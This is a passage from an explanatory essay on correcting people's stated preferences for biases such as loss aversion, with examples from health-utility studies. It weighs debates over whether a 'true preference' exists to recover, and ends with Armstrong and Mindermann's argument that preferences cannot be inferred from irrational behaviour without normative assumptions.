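|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected time trade-off | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Corrected for the utility of years only | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Corrected for loss aversion too | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Students' own rating | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

For each of the three illnesses, most students preferred the uncorrected value, though the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest. The average ratings were also closer to the uncorrected values. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's averages and conclusion do not support it. For the two worse illnesses, the values with only the small correction for the utility of years were closer to the ratings than either the uncorrected or the fully corrected values.

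The correction went in the right direction, since the students' ratings were below the uncorrected values, but it was much too large. For the middle illness, it lowered the value by 0.25, while the students' ratings were only 0.10 below the uncorrected value. One reason may be the sample's unusually high loss aversion, with a median λ of 3.8. Another may be that the students did not take the illness as their reference point, in which case the formula corrected for a bias they did not have.

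The students had produced the uncorrected values earlier in the interview and could have preferred them in order to be consistent. They also saw both numbers before giving a rating, so the rating isn't independent of those numbers. Rating scales can also have their own biases. Even so, this test is more informative than another comparison between two corrected methods because the students could reject the correction, as most of them did.

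### Predicting other choices

Analysts can also test utilities by checking whether they predict choices that were not used to calculate them. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, interpreted simple measurements of health utilities under each theory and used the results to predict how people would choose between and rank more complex options. Prospect theory did significantly better for risky options, but not for decisions about health over time.

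The first result supports only the descriptive half of the procedure, in which the analyst uses prospect theory to interpret the answers. In the other half, the analyst removes loss aversion and probability weighting before giving advice, so the advice is meant to differ from what the client would choose unaided. Whether it correctly predicts the client's choices is therefore no evidence for or against it. The second result is a problem for both halves, because health services apply a single value to both risky treatments and predictable changes in health. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues conclude that analysts should not use the standard gamble to value health.

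### Corrections for a whole population

In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) interviewed 150 members of the general public instead of students and extended the correction to states that people consider worse than death. Richelshagen and colleagues report that when participants in this later work reconsidered their values, they tended to adjust them in the same direction as the correction. As in the German study, this supports the direction of the correction but not its size.

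Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *A Feasible Estimation of a “Corrected” EQ-5D Social Tariff*, produced corrected values for a whole national system of health states, using interviews with 1,676 people in Spain. They corrected for probability weighting and for the utility of years, but not for loss aversion. Each person answered an ordinary time trade-off over ten years and a risky version, in which each option had a 50% chance of happening and otherwise the person would die. Under both expected utility and rank-dependent utility, the two answers should match for any state better than death, because the 50% chance gets the same weight on both sides. The answers differed significantly for 12 of the 18 states on one statistical test and for 8 on another. After the correction, the values still differed for 11 states on the first test and 10 on the second.

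The Spanish correction also moved the mildest states in the opposite direction from the Dutch one, raising the value of the best state from about 0.85 to 0.87. The Spanish researchers counted years upwards from death and found that each additional year adds less utility, so giving up the last two years of ten is a smaller sacrifice than it seems. With an exponent of 0.6, trading ten years ill for eight healthy years implies a utility of 0.87 rather than 0.80. In the Dutch study, Lipman and colleagues counted years downwards from the expected lifespan and found that the first years lost reduce utility the most. Correcting for that alone lowered the time trade-off value of their mildest illness from 0.67 to 0.61. Both teams corrected for curvature in the utility of years, but their different starting points for counting reversed the direction of the correction.

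### Better questions, or a second conversation

An analyst can also ask questions that the known biases affect less, instead of correcting the answers. In the trade-off method, an unknown probability weight cancels out, though Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that clients usually have to answer a few more questions. The last of the five questions in Murcia has a similar advantage. Both options offer a 35% chance of something better than death, so that chance gets the same weight in both. Loss aversion also cancels out if the reference point is death or the illness.

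But the result then depends on how people value extra years. The power curve fitted under expected utility had already raised the answer to this question from 0.46 to 0.70, and the researchers' prospect theory estimate of the exponent, 0.73, gives 0.57. Probability equivalents don't depend on how people value extra years, but they are fully exposed to loss aversion and probability weighting.

Both of Bleichrodt's teams prefer to show clients their inconsistencies and help resolve them rather than rely on a formula. The 2001 paper offers its formula only for cases in which such sessions are not possible. An analyst might tell a patient that her answer about the operation implies a utility of 0.80 for the illness, that her answer to another question implies 0.60, and ask which answer she would now change. The patient can then explain that she misread the odds, or that the thought of dying in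 surgery really does matter that much to her. A formula can't distinguish between these reasons. However, a patient may simply agree with whatever the analyst seems to want. Bleichrodt and colleagues also note that the medical staff who usually measure utilities have neither the time nor the training for these conversations, and researchers running a national survey can't hold a long discussion with every participant.

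For a single client, they recommend using several methods and first checking whether the differences affect the advice. For the patient with a probability equivalent of 80%, all the corrections gave values between 0.51 and 0.80. If the operation has a 90% chance of success, all of these values support it, and if the chance is 40%, none do. The analyst has to choose between the corrections, or go back to the patient, only when the chance of success is between 51% and 80%.

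## Whether there is a true preference to recover

An analyst who lowers a patient's utility for an illness from 0.80 to 0.51 to correct for loss aversion and probability weighting assumes that the patient already has a consistent view of the illness, which these biases have hidden. If the patient has no such view, the analyst cannot recover one, however carefully he measures the biases.

### The inner rational agent

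Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise what they call preference purification, in which an analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen without them. They object that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. Psychologists have studied the distortions in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent comes to have its preferences.

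In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in another group a mug and asked at which prices the student would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second, although every student would leave with either a mug or money. Loss aversion can explain the gap, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

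Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a household that picks a more expensive one has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by their final bills, whatever the household thinks. We have no such independent way to rank a mug against $5.

One way to define a true preference is as the choice a person would make with full information, unlimited attention, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this definition on a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Suppose Joe gains all these powers but otherwise stays the same. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. He may still find that neither is better overall, because no calculation combines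 pleasure and health into a single ranking. If he then follows his inclination and takes whichever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning, so removing his errors need not remove the effect of the display.

They make a similar point about Allais's choices. The correction procedure treats curved probability weights as an error, but the people who give Allais's answers have just read the probabilities and will repeat them correctly if asked. Choosing as if they had misjudged the odds does not show that they did. This argument goes a little too far, because a person can repeat a number correctly and still have only a rough sense of its size when comparing two lotteries. But it does mean that the analyst must show that an error occurred.

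### Replies that keep the idea of purification

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. An analyst who relies on structural rationality can ask which preferences would fit the rest of what a person wants, without claiming that an inner agent has already worked them out. But more than one set of preferences may fit, as happens with Allais's choices.

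Leonard Savage's change of mind shows why a true preference is hard to identify. He resolved the conflict between his answers to Allais's two choices by imagining a third, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he switched to the safer option in Allais's second choice. Expected utility requires all three choices to be consistent, but it gives no reason to trust the third more than the other two.

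Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, seeks a measure of welfare that still defers to people's own views. She defines a latent preference as one that a person would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from their present interests, even if it did not exist in their mind beforehand. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, replies that a person's sense of what matters may shift with context as much as their choices do. If Joe cares more about pleasure when he sees the cake first, ideal reasoning from his interests at the time will also give different answers depending on what he sees first.

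### Ranking only where choices agree

In 2016 Douglas Bernheim proposed a welfare standard that does not rely on true preferences, which he regards as fictions. He thinks people form an overall judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weight they give to each consideration can depend on the context. Even so, he argues, an analyst should defer to a person's choices unless the person misunderstood where the options would lead. In his example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks a box of pears over a box of apples because she misremembers the pears as bananas. The analyst can set that choice aside without questioning her taste in fruit.

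The remaining choices may still conflict. Bernheim ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5, depending on how the analyst asks, the analyst concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

The client in our example values every dollar equally but counts losses double. She prefers a gamble on $10,000 to a sure $5,000 when the chance of winning is above 50%, or only when it is above 67%, depending on how the analyst asks. An analyst who removes loss aversion will therefore recommend the gamble at 60%. Under Bernheim's rule, if both ways of asking are equally legitimate, neither option is better at 60%, but the gamble is better at 70% and worse at 40%.

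Bernheim and Rangel point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that these rankings can't be circular. Suppose the rule ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. If the person were offered all three, A would rule out B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. That would leave nothing to choose, but the person has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel add that no other standard ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

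The drawback of this caution is that a single conflicting choice can remove a ranking. People often answer differently when they face the same risky choice twice, so an analyst who took the word "never" literally could rank very little. In practice, the analyst must first decide which answers were mistakes.

Sugden grants that the ranking rule does not need an inner rational agent, but he disputes how Bernheim handles misunderstandings. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payment and the other the rate of return. For example, $100 invested for 12 years at 6% grows to $201. If people showed they did not understand compound interest, the researchers treated the value they gave when told the payment as correct. Sugden answers that the two descriptions are equally accurate, and that ordinary people may not value an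 investment by first working out the payment and then deciding how long they are willing to wait for it.

Asking people what payment they expect could settle part of this dispute. Someone who says $172, having added $6 a year, is wrong about a fact, much as Norma is about the boxes. But someone who says $201 and still values the two descriptions differently has made no such error. Participants in most lottery experiments see the prizes and probabilities, so an analyst will find fewer factual errors there.

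### Debiasing and regularisation

Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, distinguishes two ways to understand the correction procedure that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001. In debiasing, the analyst claims to remove errors and recover what the person truly prefers. In regularisation, the analyst replaces inconsistent preferences with similar ones that are consistent enough to use, without claiming that the person made an error.

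Regularisation consists of a descriptive theory of the patterns of preference people may have, a normative theory of the patterns the analyst will accept as a basis for decisions, and a rule that converts each pattern in the first theory into one in the second. In the 2001 procedure, the descriptive theory is a version of prospect theory and the normative theory is expected utility. The rule keeps the estimated utilities but sets loss aversion and probability weighting to neutral values.

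Sugden suggests two conditions that these parts might meet. The descriptive theory should allow every pattern that the normative theory accepts, and the rule should leave a person's preferences unchanged if they are already consistent. The 2001 procedure meets both conditions, but so can other rules, such as fitting expected utility directly to the person's answers even though it describes them imperfectly. For the client who counts losses double, the 2001 procedure gives $5,000 a utility of 0.50, while the best single compromise between her conflicting answers is about 0.58. Neither condition gives a reason to prefer one number over the other.

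The choice of descriptive theory also affects the result. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the bend in their value curve to people's declining sensitivity to changes from a reference point. That is a psychological effect like loss aversion, so an analyst might remove it too. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker treat the bend as part of the person's utility for the outcomes, and keep it. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $37. Removing the probability weighting raises it to $45, and removing the bend as well raises it to $50. Sugden accepts convenience as a reason for choosing between these theories if the analyst is regularising, but it would be a poor reason if the aim were to discover what someone truly prefers.

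### When the analyst owns the judgement

A person may prefer one treatment when a question mentions losses and another when it does not. Sugden imagines such a person answering an interviewer who has pointed out the conflict: "Why do I need to reconsider either of those choices?" Private citizens can make each decision separately, but a health service that funds a treatment for one group and refuses it to a similar group must give the public a consistent justification. On Sugden's account, the demand for consistency comes from officials' responsibilities and does not show that the citizen made an error.

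Most of the German students who saw corrected values for their time trade-offs preferred the uncorrected ones. An analyst who claims to be debiasing might attribute this to further bias. An analyst who is regularising should treat it as evidence that the values have moved too far from the preferences they are meant to represent, and has to defend the method as his own choice. Agreement between two corrected methods also means less under regularisation, because there is no true value for them to have found.

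It also limits what an analyst can claim when nobody has to decide for the person. Sugden argues that officials who steer people's private choices towards their regularised preferences should not describe this as helping people to avoid errors, though he does not rule out such policies. By contrast, a client who delegates investment choices to a financial adviser may well expect the adviser to turn conflicting answers into one consistent plan.

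Regularisation requires less psychological evidence than debiasing, but the analyst faces the same practical choices, and a patient may still ask why her answers imply 0.51 and not 0.80.

### Weighting outcomes by rank on purpose

Both interpretations of the 2001 procedure take expected utility as the standard. Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that this standard is too narrow, because a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

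Buchak describes two people who both prefer $50 for certain to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility can represent Bob's choice only by giving him a curve like Alice's, which misstates how he values money.

In Buchak's view, choosing a means to one's ends takes three judgements: how much one values each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far one will risk something worse for a chance of something better. Expected utility leaves the first two to the person but fixes the third for everyone. In her risk-weighted theory, a lottery that gives x₂ with probability p, and otherwise the worse outcome x₁, has the value

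u(x₁) + r(p) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

This is the rank-dependent utility formula for two outcomes, with r in place of w, but Buchak uses it to say what is rational and lets people supply their own probabilities. The function r represents the third judgement. If Bob's utility is a straight line and r(p) = p², a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth 0.25 · $100 = $25 to him.

The theory permits Allais's choices. Suppose again that r(p) = p², and that utility is the square root of money, scaled so that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2.24. A certain $1 million is then worth 1, slightly more than the 0.992 for a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.022, more than the 0.012 for an 11% chance of $1 million.

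If Buchak is right, an analyst who replaces Bob's decision weights with the actual probabilities removes something he cares about. The analyst would tell him to refuse $30 for a coin flip that is worth $25 to him. But her argument does not defend loss aversion, because she values a lottery by its final outcomes and gives no reason to price a mug differently after receiving it.

The formula also cannot show whether a particular person's weights express a considered policy. Someone with Bob's attitude and someone with a vague sense of the odds could have the same r. Even the usual pattern of overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones satisfies Buchak's formal conditions. The analyst has to ask people why they chose as they did, and whether they would choose the same way after seeing the average winnings.

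Buchak's original theory excludes people who always put the worst outcome first. A function r that is zero for every chance short of certainty would describe them, but it would make a coin flip between $100 and nothing no better than getting nothing for certain, which violates dominance. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, avoids this by letting the weights run over an infinite range, so the worst outcome can have infinite weight while better outcomes still count when the worst ones are equal. The coin flip is then better than getting nothing for certain. The same method can also describe people who always put the best outcome first.

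### Worse sequences of choices

Defenders of expected utility reply that rank weighting can lead a person through a series of attractive steps to a plainly worse result. Suppose Bob will receive $100 if a coin lands heads and $30 if it lands tails. Someone offers to replace the $30 with a second coin flip for $100 or nothing.

Before the first flip, Bob's arrangement is worth 30 + 0.25 · 70, or $47.50. Replacing the $30 with a second flip would give him a 75% chance of $100, which is worth 0.5625 · 100, or $56.25, so he pays $5 for the change. If the first coin lands tails, he faces a single flip worth $25, so he pays another $2 to have the $30 back. He ends up with $95 after heads and $23 after tails, whereas refusing both offers would have left him with $100 or $30.

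Someone who follows expected utility avoids this because the independence axiom keeps their ranking of the $30 and the second flip the same before and after the first coin lands. Bob can avoid it too. If he foresees his change of mind, he can refuse the first offer, but then he gives up the plan he likes best. Or he can pay the $5 and go through with the second flip, turning down an exchange he now prefers.

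The central question is whether a risk that has already passed should affect what Bob does next. A defender of rank weighting can say that Bob was choosing a spread of outcomes for the whole game, including the first flip. But many real decisions have no clear starting point, and life is harder for someone who must remember every past risk to choose well than for someone who can look only ahead. This is a real drawback of Bob's attitude, though he may think it worth accepting.

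The argument also does not show that a true preference underlies his choices. Infante and colleagues note that someone who never exchanges anything cannot lose money through swaps. Yet that person keeps whichever they start with, the mug or the money, so no ranking of the two explains what they do.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

A more general difficulty arises even if everyone agrees that people have goals and make errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied it because some AI systems are meant to learn what people want by observing them. They describe a person by a goal and a planner. The goal scores every possible action. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns the goal into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

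"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. For any goal, there is a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that ignores the goal and produces exactly what the person does. Even a complete record of how someone would act in every situation therefore cannot rule out any goal.

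Suppose a woman sells a 90% chance of $100 for $80, and treats 90% as if it were 78%. Here are two explanations:

She wants money and picks what looks best: selling scores 80 and keeping scores 78, so she sells.

She wants to lose money and picks what looks worst: selling scores −80 and keeping scores −78, so she sells.

The two explanations predict the same behavior in every other choice she could face, so we can't tell them apart by observing more of her choices. An analyst who accepted the second explanation would advise her to give her money away.

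Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The program for the second explanation is hardly longer, because it needs only two additional instructions, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planner.

Some absurd explanations of behaviour may be shorter than sensible ones. One is that people want to do exactly what they do, and do it perfectly. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of it, and this one is barely longer. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs.

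These results assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly, since in a contrived language any explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this by pointing out how much people's judgements of rationality vary. But the problem of opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture.

Bernheim gives a less extreme example. Suppose people consider only the options that pass a threshold on one scale, then choose the one with the highest score on another. One economist may say that they pick the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another may say that they pick the best option among those noticeable enough. Both accept the same model of choice, but they disagree about what is good for people.

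### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Research on utility uses several such assumptions.

One assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them and make only random errors. This rules out the woman who wants to lose money, because she would have to choose wrongly every time. Another is that the analyst knows what people want in some tasks. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people prefer more money to less, and use their bets to infer what they believe. If someone consistently bets as though a fair coin were due to land tails after a run of heads, the analyst can identify a false belief. To correct the person's other choices, the analyst must also assume that the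 same error affects those choices.

The correction formula rests on a third assumption, that errors take the form prospect theory describes. Researchers can then separate loss aversion from a bend in the utility curve by comparing answers to several kinds of question. A fourth source of evidence is which of their own choices people regard as mistakes, as in the experiments that let participants reconsider. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such judgements differ between cultures and can change with the order of questions.

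Knowing how a person reached a decision may also help identify their preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win and think, from the cards, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better. She acts the same way in both cases, but an observer could tell them apart from a record of her calculations, provided the observer knew what each step represented.

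A wrong assumption about errors can produce a badly wrong utility curve. Suppose a client refuses Rabin's even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth because she counts losses double. An analyst who allows only for random errors has to explain her refusals with a concave utility curve over wealth, which wrongly predicts that she will refuse bets with much larger losses whatever the prize. Observing more refusals will make the analyst more confident in the wrong curve.

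Researchers who use computers to infer people's goals have met the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies from 2015 in which Owain Evans and colleagues showed that inference can fail when it treats systematic errors as random. They also cite later work on how a wrong model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, submitted to a 2019 conference, describes an attempt to learn the errors along with the goal. The method starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt, but the result still depends on assuming near-rationality at the start, because a planner that began by pursuing the opposite goal badly could fit the same behaviour.
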